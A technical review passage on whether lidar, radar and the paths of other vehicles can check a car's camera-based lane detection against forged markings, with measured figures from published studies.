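A network that completes a faint line from its surroundings may also complete a forged one. The Tencent researchers suspected Tesla's camera network of doing this before they tried their stickers. The classical detector is less accurate, but a person can check why it accepted a line.

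### Distance, road shape and darkness

Eckelmann and colleagues compared a 64-layer lidar with a camera on a test field in Dresden, where one line was 3M retroreflective tape. The lidar followed the tape for up to 31 meters and the camera for up to 16. The lidar missed the tape in 7.9% of frames, and the camera missed it in 22.7%. The comparison favored the lidar, because the camera had a resolution of only 640 × 480 pixels and the course had tight curves that took lines out of the camera's view.

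The lidar itself was limited by the gaps between its layers. Its 64 layers cover 45°, so they are about 0.7° apart. From a height of 1.8 meters, neighboring layers hit the road about 3 meters apart when the road surface is 20 meters away, and about 8 meters apart at 30 meters. A short painted dash can fall between them.

Newer or more specialized sensors have a longer range. The 2023 study of marking materials compared intensities out to 45 meters. The median intensity fell by 36% between the nearest 15 meters and the farthest 15 for the line with standard beads, and by 13% for the textured line. *Lane Marking Detection for Highway Scenes based on Solid-state LiDARs* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a range of more than 100 meters from a self-driving truck.

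The range determines how much warning a cross-check could give. At 45 mph, 31 meters is about one and a half seconds of driving, and 100 meters is about five. The dirty road patch took a car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds. A cross-check using the shorter-range lidar could therefore detect a disagreement before the car left its lane, but would have little time to confirm it over several scans.

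A lidar can use the shape of the road as well as intensity to locate a lane. Luo, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *M2-3DLaneNet*, separated the two contributions by training the same lidar network twice on recordings from Waymo's research vehicles. With only the positions of the points, the network had an F-score of 49.5. Adding intensity and elongation, a measure of how far the returning pulse is stretched in time, raised the score to 53.8. Persformer, a leading camera model at the time, scored 53.3. These scores are outdated as a measure of what lane networks can do, but the comparison between inputs is still informative.

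Luo and colleagues conclude that intensity is the main feature that distinguishes lines, yet the network got most of its score without it. Lane lines usually run parallel to curbs, and the dataset counts curbs among its lines, so the shape of the road is a good guide to where the lines should be. This suggests using the road's shape as evidence, since no flat marking could corrupt it. But a network that infers a line from the curb hasn't detected the paint, and it may be wrong wherever the lane and the road edge diverge.

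The position errors are also encouraging. For the lines it matched correctly, the lidar network was off sideways by an average of 0.46 meters near the car and 0.44 meters farther away, compared with 0.48 and 0.56 meters for Persformer. The map check in LaneGuard raised an alarm only at an average gap of about 4.5 meters, so a lidar that finds the line could expose a much smaller shift.

Finding the line is the harder part. A score near 54 means the network often missed lines or reported false ones, even though the test allowed errors of up to 1.5 meters. But the test covered all the lines within 75 meters, and the two lines beside the car are presumably easier to detect.

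More recent tests in the dark show the clearest advantage for lidar. For *Cyclops*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) mounted a low-cost lidar and a camera on a slow ground robot. A network combined five lidar scans and filled the gaps between the points to make a complete intensity image. The researchers then trained separate copies of one lane detector, LaneATT, on camera images and on intensity images, using the same roughly 1,300 labeled scenes.

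| Input to the lane detector | F1 in bright light | F1 in near-darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 96.2% | 68.5% |
| Lidar intensity image | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| Lidar image with artificial color | 95.4% | 94.7% |

The last row comes from another network, which colored the intensity images to look like photographs and needed no camera while in use. This coloring is the paper's main subject.

The test had only 200 images, and the comparison in darkness probably understates how well a camera can do. Gao and colleagues kept their dark recordings for testing, so the copy of LaneATT used for the camera had apparently been trained only on bright images. A car at night also has headlights, while the robot drove with almost no light. In bright light, the lidar and camera scores were close enough to show that lidar intensity alone can support good lane detection on a dry road. But the robot moved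 at walking pace, so the result may not hold at highway speed.

### False lines made of light

A lidar should expose a projected line more easily than any other forgery, because the projection doesn't change how the asphalt reflects a laser. A lidar also accepts only light close to its own wavelength and detects short pulses rather than a steady glow. The intensity image should therefore show any real lines but not the projected one.

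The same reasoning applies to the slotted canopy that let through two bright stripes of sunlight. Sunlight contains near-infrared light, which adds background noise and can hide weak returns, but it cannot make bare asphalt return a stronger pulse.

These conclusions are inferred from how a lidar works. None of the lidar studies above tested a false line projected onto a road. The nearest measured evidence is that Certad and colleagues' detector worked as well facing a low sun as in ordinary daylight, and that Gao and colleagues' intensity images changed little between daylight and near-darkness.

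The check is most useful where the real lines are in good condition, because the lidar can then locate the correct lane as well as expose the false one. On an unmarked road, the lidar would find no line, and the car would have to determine whether the camera had detected a projection or a real line too worn for the lidar to register.

### Printed patches and matt tape

A dirty road patch should look quite different in lidar data than in a camera image. It has no glass beads, so its laser return should be closer to that of asphalt than to that of road paint. Its pattern also exploits a particular camera network, and there is no reason to expect it to bend a lane detected from laser intensity.

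The ink partly determines whether the pattern appears in the intensity image. Inks that contain carbon absorb near-infrared light much as they absorb visible light, while many dyes that look dark to the eye let near-infrared light through. Two patches that look the same to a driver could therefore reflect 905-nanometer light differently, and a result at that wavelength may not hold at 1,550 nanometers.

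A lidar would also blur fine details. The lidar in the 2023 study of marking materials had a beam 1.5 milliradians wide and 3.6 milliradians high. At 30 meters, its spot on the road would be about 4.5 centimeters wide and 1.8 meters long, which would average out much of the pattern.

However, the patch could hide the true lane from the lidar. Sato and colleagues' patches were wider than a highway lane, with any covered lane lines redrawn on top. A camera can detect a printed line, but the print has no beads. If the patch covered the real paint, the lidar might find no lines for 24 to 36 meters. This mismatch would be a reason to doubt the camera's lane, but the car would have no other lane to follow unless the lidar could find the road edge or the lines beyond the patch. If the attacker left the real paint exposed, the lidar should still detect the true lane.

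Ordinary white tape without beads is a harder case. In the table of $R_L$ values, a matt white surface returns about a ninth as much light as a flat line with standard beads, but still more than twice as much as asphalt, so a detector that looks for anything brighter than the road might accept the tape.

Otsu's method can make this mistake because it sets its threshold relative to the reflections in the layer. If a layer contains strongly reflecting paint, the threshold will probably fall between the paint and the tape, and the tape will count as road. If the real lines are missing or badly worn, the tape may be the brightest thing in the layer and be classified as a marking.

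A fixed threshold for return strength, if set high enough to exclude matt white tape, would also exclude many old but genuine lines. The conventional line in Dresden had an $R_L$ of only 50, about twice the estimate for the tape, and the gap would shrink further as the line lost its remaining beads. So lidar can probably expose matt tape on a freshly marked road, but much less reliably on a road with worn markings.

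All of this is also inference, because the lidar studies above measured genuine road markings, and none measured printer ink or ordinary matt tape at either wavelength. A simple experiment comparing a printed patch and a few kinds of tape with new and worn paint would settle much of the question.

### Genuine materials and hidden lines

A forged line made of real road paint with beads looks the same to a lidar as a genuine one. Measurements show the same for road-marking tape. *Visibility of various road markings for machine vision* (Burghardt, Popp and colleagues, 2021) compared eight markings and found that textured markings with premium beads performed about as well as tape. Both the camera and the lidar recognized dry markings well.

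Tape can even be easier for a lidar to detect than the real line. Eckelmann and colleagues set their lidar threshold high enough to pick out retroreflective tape, so their detector ignored the conventional lines on the same test field. They chose that threshold deliberately to test the tape, and no attack was involved, but a car with a similar setting could accept a forged tape line and miss the painted one beside it. The lidar would then confirm the camera's error.

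Lidar can sometimes tell materials apart, so it might detect that a false line is made of a different material from the rest. In *Leveraging LiDAR intensity to evaluate roadway pavement marking retroreflectivity*, Brinster, Hodaei and colleagues (2024) used intensity to sort the lines along 73 miles of interstate into durable tape, other markings, and markings that needed maintenance. A car might respond to a sudden change of material by driving more cautiously, but the change would be weak evidence of a forgery because road crews also repaint missing stretches of tape with ordinary paint.

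An opaque cover over a real line creates the opposite problem, because neither sensor then detects the line. Some indirect evidence comes from one of the two Indiana highways, where crews had applied crack sealant on and beside the markings, covering part of the paint in places. Including that road lowered the share of intensity variation explained by retroreflectivity from 87% to 75% for the edge line, and from 63% to 50% for the center line. This shows that material on top of a marking disturbs the measurement, but the researchers did not test a complete cover.

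A lidar is unlikely to detect the cover by its thickness. At 20 meters, a sheet 2 millimeters thick would shorten the laser's path by about 2.2 centimeters, which is similar to the stated accuracy of the lidars in the Indiana and marking-material studies (2 to 3 centimeters). Averaging many points might help, but the laser makes a long spot on the road, so each return mixes light from a range of distances.

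Removing a line should also hide it from both sensors, since the beads come off with the paint. The lidar may be more helpful when a road crew has removed the line legitimately. Grinding often leaves a pale scar that a camera can mistake for paint, but without beads the scar should return much less laser light than a good line. Leftover beads could still brighten the return enough to resemble a line. The Indiana researchers measured low intensity where markings were worn or absent, but they did not study scars from removal.

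### Cracks, concrete and water

A cross-check also has to work on ordinary roads without constant false alarms. Eckelmann and colleagues list bitumen joints among the features that cause false lane detections in cameras, because their contrast is similar to a lane marking's. Bitumen has no beads, so a lidar could correct the camera. But on the same road, bitumen used to seal cracks may hide enough of the real line to make the lidar miss it.

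Retroreflecting objects can cause lidar errors when the camera is right. At one place on the Dresden course, they returned so much light that the lidar lost the line. Cheng and colleagues found that concrete can also weaken the contrast that a simple threshold relies on.

Even good detectors disagree fairly often. In bright light, a detector using Gao and colleagues' lidar images missed 5.5% of true lines, and 5.2% of the lines it reported were false. If an image contains four lines and the misses are unrelated, it will miss at least one in about a fifth of images. A car could not reasonably sound an alarm at every disagreement, so it would have to wait for one that lasts or that concerns the lines it is steering by, and waiting uses up some of the warning time.

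Water is a more serious problem because it can leave the lidar with no evidence at all. A wet road acts partly like a mirror and reflects the pulse forward, away from the car. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) list wet roads among the mirror-like surfaces that distort lidar measurements. Certad and colleagues tried to test their detector in rain, but their lidar could not detect the road under a layer of water.

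Better markings reduce the problem. Burghardt and colleagues found that, in wet conditions, highly retroreflective markings performed best. SWARCO's *Visible Road Markings for the Mobility of the Future* reports that lidar sometimes lost plain markings in the wet but could still detect a textured marking, which drained the water. SWARCO sells such markings, but its explanation is plausible because beads that stand above the water can still return light.

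On a dry road with good paint, the lidar's failure to detect a line that the camera reports is evidence against the camera's line. In heavy rain it is hardly evidence at all, so an attacker who waits for rain may face a car that can no longer use lidar to check its camera.

### Attacks with reflective surfaces

An attacker can mislead a lidar too, for example with reflective surfaces. A mirror can send a pulse away from the sensor, so that a real object disappears from the point cloud. It can also send the pulse to another object and back, and the software then places a false object behind the mirror. Yahia and colleagues produced both effects with ordinary mirrors, and the false objects caused an experimental car to make an emergency stop.

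Some newer lidars resist false laser pulses by varying the timing of their own pulses or marking them so they can be recognized. This doesn't protect against a mirror, which returns the lidar's own light. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a moving mirror against a modern lidar with such protection. They attacked the software that tracks the vehicle's position from successive scans, not lane detection, and caused errors of up to 6.03 meters.

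Nagata and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which highly reflective objects changed the intensity and distance a lidar measured, and shiny sheets removed returns from the ground. These experiments concerned object detection, and none tried to move a lane line, so the effect of such materials on a lidar lane detector is uncertain.

Making a line disappear from the lidar data is probably easier than moving it. A shiny surface on the road could remove the returns from the paint, but the false points created by a mirror often lie above or below the road, and the first steps of a detector like Certad and colleagues' would discard many of them. To steer a car that checks its camera against lidar, an attacker would need a false lidar line in the same place as the false camera line, and real road-marking tape would produce both with far less effort than a mirror.

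The position errors matter more for a car that compares the camera's lane with a stored map. Six meters is more than one and a half highway lanes, so a car that relied on its lidar to locate itself on the map could check the camera against the wrong lane.

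## What can radar say about where the lane lies?

Radar hardly registers lane markings, so the paint, tape, printed patches or projected light used to mislead a camera have almost no effect on it. But it detects many road edges, such as guardrails, barriers and some curbs. A car can compare the lane its camera detects with such an edge, though the edge only limits where the lane could be.

### What a radar measures

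Most car radars work at about 77 GHz, which gives a wavelength of 3.9 millimeters, roughly 4,000 times that of a lidar's light. Feng (2019), in *Lane and Road Marking Detection with a High Resolution Automotive Radar*, explains how such a radar measures distance, speed and direction. It transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily by an amount $B$ over a time $T$. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference $\Delta f$ gives the distance to the object:

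$$r = \frac{c\,T\,\Delta f}{2B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The radar repeats this sweep many times. If the distance to the object is changing, the phase of the echo shifts from one sweep to the next, which gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar (its Doppler speed). Several antennas side by side receive the same echo at slightly different phases, which gives its direction.

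Radar measures distance and speed more precisely than direction. Feng's prototype could separate objects 14 centimeters apart in distance, or 0.045 meters per second apart in speed. At 50 meters, a direction error of 1° shifts an echo sideways by almost 0.9 meters, a quarter of the width of a highway lane. Ordinary car radars also reduce each scan to a short list of points. Newer imaging radars, also called 4D radars, also measure height, but their points are still sparser than a lidar's.

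Feng found that ordinary road markings return too little power for a radar to detect. The road reflects most of the signal forward, away from the car, and paint barely changes that because it is much thinner than the wavelength. The glass beads that return laser light are mostly less than a millimeter across, too small to focus radar waves.

Upright objects return much more of the radar signal. In Feng's measurements, a guardrail's echoes came mainly from its regularly spaced posts, probably because the long smooth rail reflects most of the signal away like a mirror. Curbs and grass produced denser and less regular echoes.

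Engineers can also make markings that radar detects. Feng tested small metal reflectors, and a radar could detect one 10 millimeters high from about 40 meters away. The University of Michigan's *Road lane/edge marker for Automotive Radars* describes reflectors at most 0.25 millimeters thick that fit inside a lane sticker. If such stickers became common, an attacker could use them to forge a lane line that both the camera and the radar would detect.

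### From echoes to a road edge

To find the road edge, software first has to separate stationary objects from traffic. If the car is moving at speed $v$, a stationary object at an angle $\theta$ from its direction of travel approaches at $v\cos\theta$, which radar measures as Doppler speed. At 20 meters per second (45 mph), a guardrail post 30° to the side approaches at 17.3 meters per second, while a car ahead traveling at the same speed as the radar car has a Doppler speed of zero. Wu and Noh (2025), in *Road Boundary Detection Using 4D mmWave Radar for Autonomous Driving*, discarded any echo whose speed differed by more than 1 meter per second from that of a stationary object at the same angle. This removes most moving traffic but keeps parked cars.

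A single scan may contain only a few echoes from the edge, so many methods combine several scans, using the car's motion to calculate where earlier echoes would now appear. Errors in the estimated motion smear the points, especially in turns. To avoid this, Kingery and Song (2023), in *Road Boundary Estimation Using Sparse Automotive Radar Inputs*, stored only the fitted edge instead of old echoes. Their software moves the edge to match the car's motion and corrects it with each new scan. It estimates the motion from the radar's own Doppler measurements, so a forged marking cannot affect this step.

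Kingery and Song describe each side of the road with one equation, which can represent either a straight line or a circular arc:

$$\beta_1(x^2+y^2)+\beta_2x+\beta_3y+\beta_4=0$$

Here $x$ is the distance ahead and $y$ the distance to the right. When $\beta_1$ is zero, the equation gives a straight line. For example, $y-3=0$ describes a straight guardrail 3 meters to the right. Only the ratios between the four coefficients matter, so three echoes are enough to define a candidate curve.

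The software proposes curves with a version of RANSAC, the method that Certad and colleagues used to find the road surface in lidar data. This version favors echoes that don't fit any existing curve. The software then calculates the probability that each echo belongs to each curve or is an outlier, and refits the curves using these probabilities as weights. This reduces the influence of a signpost or a tree without the software having to make a firm decision about every echo. The software removes curves that no longer match any echoes and takes the nearest remaining curve on each side as the road edge.

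### When the radar edge depends on the camera

Some earlier methods used the camera's lane to interpret the radar echoes. Lundquist and Schön (2009), in *Estimation of the Free Space in Front of a Moving Vehicle*, tested one on Swedish highways and rural roads in a Volvo S80. The system estimates the lane from the camera and refines the estimate with the car's motion sensors and the paths of vehicles ahead. It sorts stationary echoes by which side of this lane they lie on and fits a curve to each group. It then discards echoes more than one and a half lane widths from the curve and fits again.

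The method also requires the heading and curvature of the road edge to stay within about 10% of the lane's, which keeps stray echoes from distorting the edge. In one example without this constraint, a structure on the opposite side of the highway pulled the edge off course. But the rule also removes much of the radar's independence. Suppose a forged marking bends the estimated lane to a radius of 200 meters beside a straight guardrail. The software could then fit only edges with radii between about 182 and 222 meters, apart from a small extra tolerance. The radar edge would bend with the false lane and appear to confirm it.

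Lundquist, Orguner and Schön used the camera less in *Tracking Stationary Extended Objects for Road Mapping using Radar Measurements*. They tracked each guardrail as a separate line with a Kalman filter, and used the estimated lane only to start a new line, which had to run parallel to it. If the car was already tracking a guardrail when it reached a forged marking, the tracked line would presumably keep the guardrail's true shape.

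Neither method was designed to check the camera. To check it, the car would need to estimate the edge without using the camera's lane, as Kingery and Song did.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Kingery and Song tested their method with a Continental automotive radar on three curbed roads totaling about a kilometer. They counted an estimate as a failure if it was missing or its error was unusually far from the average, and they left failures out of the error figures.

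| Road | Left error | Right error | Left failures | Right failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, little clutter (300 m) | 7.4 cm | 10.7 cm | 0% | 1.0% |
| Straight and curved sections (500 m) | 9.4 cm | 11.0 cm | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Straight, with clutter and a driveway (220 m) | 7.5 cm | 10.0 cm | 0.6% | 14.0% |

These errors are small compared with a lane width, but they exclude any constant offset. The reference points lay about 20 centimeters closer to the road than the radar's edge, so Kingery and Song subtracted the average difference over each drive. The errors are therefore a good guide to whether radar can detect a change in the gap between lane and edge, but a weaker guide to whether it can measure the gap itself.

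Wu and Noh's imaging radar handled a wider range of roads, including highways, city streets and winding mountain roads in Beijing's Changping District. Their software removed overhead structures by height, merged three scans and used a trained neural network to pick out road-edge points. It then grouped the points and fitted a curve to each group. The network classified 93% of points correctly.

The median distance error was only 2.3 centimeters, but this may understate the radar's position error. Each scan's error is an average over its detected and true edge points. If the true points were radar echoes labeled with the help of lidar, as the training method suggests, then a correctly classified echo counts as having no error, however inaccurately the radar measured its position. Wu and Noh also reported a median of 2.34 meters for the largest mismatch in each scan. A typical scan therefore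 had at least one point far from the true edge, and a single such point at long range can bend a fitted curve.

When Wu and Noh removed the comparison with the previous scan's edge, the median distance error rose from 2.3 to about 31 centimeters. A car that has followed a guardrail for some time should therefore locate it much more accurately than one that has just reached it.

*4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies available up to August 2026. It describes road-edge detection with imaging radar as an early-stage field and gives only one example, Wu and Noh's system.

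Radar may be most useful in rain, which can leave a lidar unable to detect the road surface. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking*, rate both sensors as excellent in poor light, but in bad weather they rate radar as excellent and lidar as only fair. But neither Kingery and Song nor Wu and Noh report separate results for rain, so it is uncertain how accurately radar locates the road edge in rain.

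### Why an edge doesn't locate the lane

A guardrail limits where the lane can be, because a lane line cannot lie behind it. But the shoulder may be narrow or wide, and other lanes may lie between the guardrail and the lane.

Suppose a car is in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane, with a guardrail 3.0 meters to the right of the true right-hand line. A forged marking makes both lane lines appear 1.0 meter further left. The car then steers left to the middle of the false lane.

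| Situation | Car's center to detected right line | Car's center to guardrail | Gap between line and guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forged marking | 1.8 m | 4.8 m | 3.0 m |
| False lane detected | 0.8 m | 4.8 m | 4.0 m |
| Car has followed the false lane | 1.8 m | 5.8 m | 4.0 m |

The gap is the useful quantity because it doesn't change when the car moves within its lane. The forged marking increases it from 3.0 to 4.0 meters, where it stays after the car moves. But a 4-meter shoulder is possible, so the car can detect the forgery from the gap only if it has the correct shoulder width for comparison.

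The car could get the width from a detailed map or from its own recent measurements. If the gap has been close to 3.0 meters for several hundred meters, a sudden increase of 1.0 meter is suspicious. That increase is about ten times the radar errors that Kingery and Song measured, although the camera adds some error too. Wu and Noh's radar made about ten scans a second, so a similar radar would complete about nine scans before the dirty road patch took the car out of its lane. That should be enough to tell a lasting change from one bad measurement.

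An attacker could try to avoid a sudden change by moving the false line gradually, so that the shoulder appeared to widen. This would require a much longer forged marking, which would be harder to install unnoticed.

Unless the width is known or steady, radar can't use the guardrail to detect a shift into the next lane. A false lane one full lane to the left would increase the gap to the rail to 6.6 meters, the same gap the car would measure if it were correctly driving in the second lane from the rail. On a two-lane road, the car could enter the oncoming lane without crossing the limit set by the guardrail.

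A second guardrail on the far side doesn't solve this problem. Feng trained a neural network to mark the space between two highway guardrails. It performed well, with an F1 score of about 0.9, but the rails could be up to about 20 meters apart, which leaves room for several lanes. When only one rail was present, the network marked no road.

Radar protects better when the detected lane shifts towards the guardrail, because the lane eventually reaches a physical obstacle. Radar can help keep the car from hitting the guardrail even when it cannot determine which lane the car should be in.

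### Comparing the shape of the edge and the lane

The shape of the road edge can be more useful than its position, because comparing shapes doesn't require knowing the shoulder's width. Lane lines usually run parallel to a guardrail, so if the guardrail stays straight while the detected lane bends, one of the two measurements is probably wrong.

If a forged marking bends the detected lane away from a straight guardrail with a radius $R$, the gap at a distance $x$ ahead is approximately

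$$g(x)=g_0+\frac{x^2}{2R}$$

where $g_0$ is the gap beside the car. For a radius of 200 meters, the gap grows by 0.25 meters at 10 meters ahead, 1.0 meter at 20 meters and 2.25 meters at 30 meters. A radar direction error of 1° would move an echo sideways by 0.17, 0.35 and 0.52 meters at the same distances. The gap grows faster than the error, so the comparison improves with distance as long as the radar still has reliable echoes from the edge.

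The shape comparison is well suited to detecting the dirty road patch, which works by bending the detected lane. Two straight false lines parallel to the guardrail are harder to detect this way. The two stripes of sunlight in the canopy experiment could form such a lane, and the comparison might then show a problem only briefly, while the detected lane moved from the true lines to the false ones.

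These are estimates based on geometry. Kingery and Song measured ordinary roads without forged markings, as did Wu and Noh, so their results don't show how often this comparison would catch an attack.

### Exits, roadworks and missing edges

Lanes don't always run parallel to the edge of the road. At a highway exit, the guardrail may follow the ramp while the correct lane continues straight ahead, causing a false alarm. A forged line leading towards the ramp could match the guardrail's shape. Lundquist and Schön included a term in one of their models for places where an extra lane joins and the edge moves outward, but a car would still have to distinguish such places from an attack.

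Roadworks cause a similar problem, since crews may move the lane lines but leave the guardrail in place. *Real world use case evaluation of radar retro reflectors* (2024) compared camera lane detection with a radar approach in cases of shifted lanes and sun glare. Temporary radar reflectors along the new lane could give the car evidence that the lane has really moved.

Edges can also disappear or change direction. Lundquist and colleagues found a gap in one tracked guardrail near an exit, probably because a dip in the road sent the radar beam over the rail. In Kingery and Song's tests, the estimated edge sometimes veered into a driveway, and a passing vehicle once hid the real edge. Wu and Noh split the edge wherever echoes were missing for more than 6 meters, so the software would not draw a barrier across an intersection.

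Some roads have no barrier or curb. Kingery and Song include examples where their method still estimated an edge on such roads, presumably from vegetation or rough ground, but they give no error figures for these cases. Wu and colleagues point out that the lack of a radar return doesn't mean that the space is empty, so the car cannot assume that the road has become wider just because it no longer detects the edge. A stretch without a clear edge would be an obvious place for an attacker to put a forged marking.

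### Ghost edges and planted reflectors

When a radar's signal returns by an indirect path, as a lidar's pulse does after hitting a mirror, the radar can detect edges that don't exist. For example, a signal that travels from the car to a guardrail and back twice can produce a false second guardrail at twice the distance.

*High Resolution Millimeter Wave Imaging For Self-Driving Cars* (2019) found that false reflections made up 20% of the reflections in the median radar image of cars. Road-edge software should remove many of them, because they have the wrong speed or don't form a steady curve. Choosing the nearest edge also helps when the false one lies behind the real one, unless a passing vehicle hides the real edge. Tunnels are particularly difficult because their walls are curved and reflective. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) describes a roadside radar system for tunnels that moves false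 points to their true positions instead of discarding them.

An attacker could also create a false edge. Feng's tests suggest small metal reflectors would be enough, since even those 5 millimeters high were detectable from about 30 meters. In the example above, the forged line lies 4.0 meters from the guardrail. A row of reflectors on the shoulder, 1.0 meter closer to the road than the rail, would reduce the apparent gap to the original 3.0 meters. A method that always chose the nearest edge might then mistake the row for the guardrail and fail to detect the false lane.

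This attack is hypothetical, and it would be harder than forging a line for the camera alone. The row would have to start in the right place and follow the false lane closely, and the real guardrail would still return echoes from behind the row. Software that tracked both edges could flag the second one for appearing suddenly. An attacker might instead transmit false radar signals. This would leave nothing on the road, but the equipment would have to imitate a steady edge as the car moved past.

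## Can the paths of other vehicles show where the lane runs?

A vehicle ahead usually drives in the lane, so its path can show how the road bends. The path can also show, less reliably, where the middle of the lane is, to within about half a meter at a normal following distance. It is evidence against a forged marking only if the marking has not misled the vehicle ahead as well. Engineers have mostly used such paths to improve the camera's lane estimate rather than to check it, and their software tends to discard a vehicle whose path differs sharply from the estimated road.

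### From positions to a path

A car measures another vehicle's position relative to itself, and both are moving. To recover the path, software has to convert every earlier position into the car's current coordinates. Elster and Henrysson (2026), in *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo's truck business, describe the steps. If the car has moved by $\Delta\mathbf{p}$ and turned by an angle $\Delta\psi$ since the last observation, each stored position $\mathbf{p}$ becomes

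$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathbf{R}(-\Delta\psi)\,(\mathbf{p}-\Delta\mathbf{p})$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is a rotation. The correction is important because a turn of only half a degree shifts a point 45 meters ahead by 0.39 meters sideways in the car's own coordinates. Without it, the software would mistake the car's turning for movement by the other vehicle.

The car's speed and turning rate come from its motion sensors, so a forged marking cannot affect this step, though that may not hold for every design. Lundquist and Schön's *Joint Ego-Motion and Road Geometry Estimation* estimates the car's motion and the road's shape in one calculation that also uses the camera, so a false lane could influence the estimated motion.

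Every correction adds a little error, so Elster and Henrysson's software treats older points as less certain and gives them less weight when it fits a curve. The curve is a clothoid, whose curvature changes steadily along its length. Road designers use clothoids to join straight sections to bends. Five numbers describe the curve: the two coordinates of its starting point, its heading, its curvature and the rate at which its curvature changes.

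The software uses a vehicle's path only if the vehicle is traveling in the same direction as the car and both the camera and the radar have tracked it for at least 50 meters. At 30 meters per second (67 mph) that takes 1.7 seconds, so the software cannot yet use the path of a vehicle that has just cut in.

The paths of vehicles in neighboring lanes are useful too, once the software has shifted them by a lane width. It compares each vehicle's position with the expected positions of the car's own lane and the lanes to its left and right, and chooses the most probable lane. If none is probable enough, it ignores the path. On a highway drive, it chose the correct lane more than 99% of the time.

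### Estimating the road and the traffic together

Eidehall, Gustafsson and Pohl (2007), in *Joint road geometry estimation and vehicle tracking*, demonstrated that the sideways movement of vehicles ahead can improve an estimate of the road's shape. Two of them set out the underlying model with Thomas Schön in another paper, Schön, Eidehall and Gustafsson's *Lane departure detection for improved road geometry estimation*. The model uses coordinates that bend with the road, so that $y_i$ is the sideways position of vehicle $i$ relative to the car's lane, whatever the road's shape. Its central assumptions are

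$$\dot{y}_i = 0, \qquad \dot{c}_0 = v\,c_1$$

The first equation means that each vehicle's lateral position on the road stays constant. In the second, $c_0$ is the road's curvature at the car, $c_1$ is the rate at which the curvature changes with distance, and $v$ is the car's speed. The camera measures the lane's width and curvature, and the car's position and heading within the lane. The radar measures the positions of the other vehicles.

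If the radar finds that all the vehicles ahead are moving to the right, the model attributes the movement to a right-hand bend, because it assumes that the vehicles are keeping to their lanes. The effect is large enough to measure. In a bend with a radius of about 560 meters, like one in Schön and colleagues' recordings, a vehicle 45 meters ahead is about 1.8 meters to the side of the car's straight-ahead line.

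Hammarstrand, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Long-range road geometry estimation using moving vehicles and road-side observations*, extended the method to 200 meters. They describe the road as five connected clothoids, each 50 meters long. Besides the rate of curvature change in each piece, their model contains the car's offset from the lane center, the road's heading and curvature at the car, and the lane width. From each moving vehicle they use only its heading $\phi_j$, which should match the heading of the road, $\varphi_r$, at the nearest point $s_j$:

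$$\phi_j = \varphi_r(s_j) + \text{noise}$$

The system was tested on two sets of recordings, using other vehicles, lane markings and guardrails together to estimate the lane center. On straight and winding highways, the estimate was within half a lane width (1.75 meters) of the true center 97% of the time at 100 meters and 72% of the time at 200 meters. On a mountain highway, it was that close at 200 meters 63% of the time, excluding drives through tunnels.

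These tests mainly measure what vehicles add to a working camera. In *Bayesian road estimation using on-board sensors* (García-Fernández, Hammarstrand and colleagues, 2014), the camera could typically describe lane markings up to 60 meters ahead, while the radar detected objects up to about 200 meters away. Elster and Henrysson likewise found that adding vehicles and map data made little difference at 50 meters but helped increasingly beyond that. A forged marking corrupts lane detection in the nearer stretch, where the camera normally works well without other data.

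In another, more relevant test, Elster and Henrysson updated their lane estimate on a curving rural road using only the path of a vehicle 40 to 90 meters ahead. The error stayed fairly steady out to about 80 meters and then grew. A vehicle's path can therefore support a lane estimate for a while without continuous lane-marking measurements. However, the test always had a vehicle ahead, and they measured the error against a centerline reconstructed from the car's own lane-marking measurements, so the test did not check accuracy independently.

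### How precise is the path?

At 30 meters per second with a 1.5-second gap, the lead vehicle is 45 meters ahead. García-Fernández and colleagues give the supplier's figure for their radar's accuracy in direction as 0.5°, which amounts to 0.39 meters at that distance. The driver ahead also wanders within the lane. If the wandering is typically 0.25 meters and unrelated to the radar error, the total is

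$$\sqrt{0.39^2+0.25^2}\approx 0.47\text{ meters}$$

The 0.25 meters is an assumption. Hammarstrand and colleagues set their filter to allow for a heading error of 1.75° plus 1.5° per 100 meters of distance, but this allowance covers sensor error as well as driving. The table also includes a more precise sensor, with an error of 0.3°.

| Distance to lead vehicle | Sensor error at 0.5° | Total with wandering | Total with a 0.3° sensor |
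|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.22 m | 0.33 m | 0.28 m |
| 45 m | 0.39 m | 0.47 m | 0.34 m |
| 90 m | 0.79 m | 0.82 m | 0.53 m |

The total error at 45 meters is almost two-thirds of the 0.735-meter drift that takes a centered car out of a highway lane, so a single observation of the lead vehicle cannot reliably reveal a small sideways shift. A false bend is much easier to detect. If a forged marking makes a straight lane appear to curve with a radius of 200 meters out to 45 meters ahead, the detected lane center at that distance is about 5 meters from the true one, more than ten times the total error.

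Repeated observations reduce random errors but not constant ones, such as those from a slightly misaligned radar or a driver who habitually keeps left. Adding vehicles likewise doesn't reduce an error they all share. Three vehicles at 45 meters would reduce the total error from 0.47 to 0.27 meters if all their errors were unrelated, but only to 0.42 meters if the radar error were the same for all three.

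Elster and Henrysson chose settings that are more cautious than this estimate. They assume an error of 1.5 meters for a path that begins beside the car, but only about 0.34 meters at a distance of 45 meters for a lane line detected with full confidence. Filters of this kind weight measurements roughly by the inverse square of the assumed error, so a lane line at that distance would count about 19 times as much as the path.

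### Sideways shifts

Other vehicles' paths can fail to reveal a false lane that runs parallel to the true one. Hammarstrand and colleagues' method uses only the heading of other vehicles, and a vehicle driving straight has the same heading as a false lane one meter to its left. Elster and Henrysson's method uses sideways position, but it first assigns each vehicle to a lane using the current estimate of the road.

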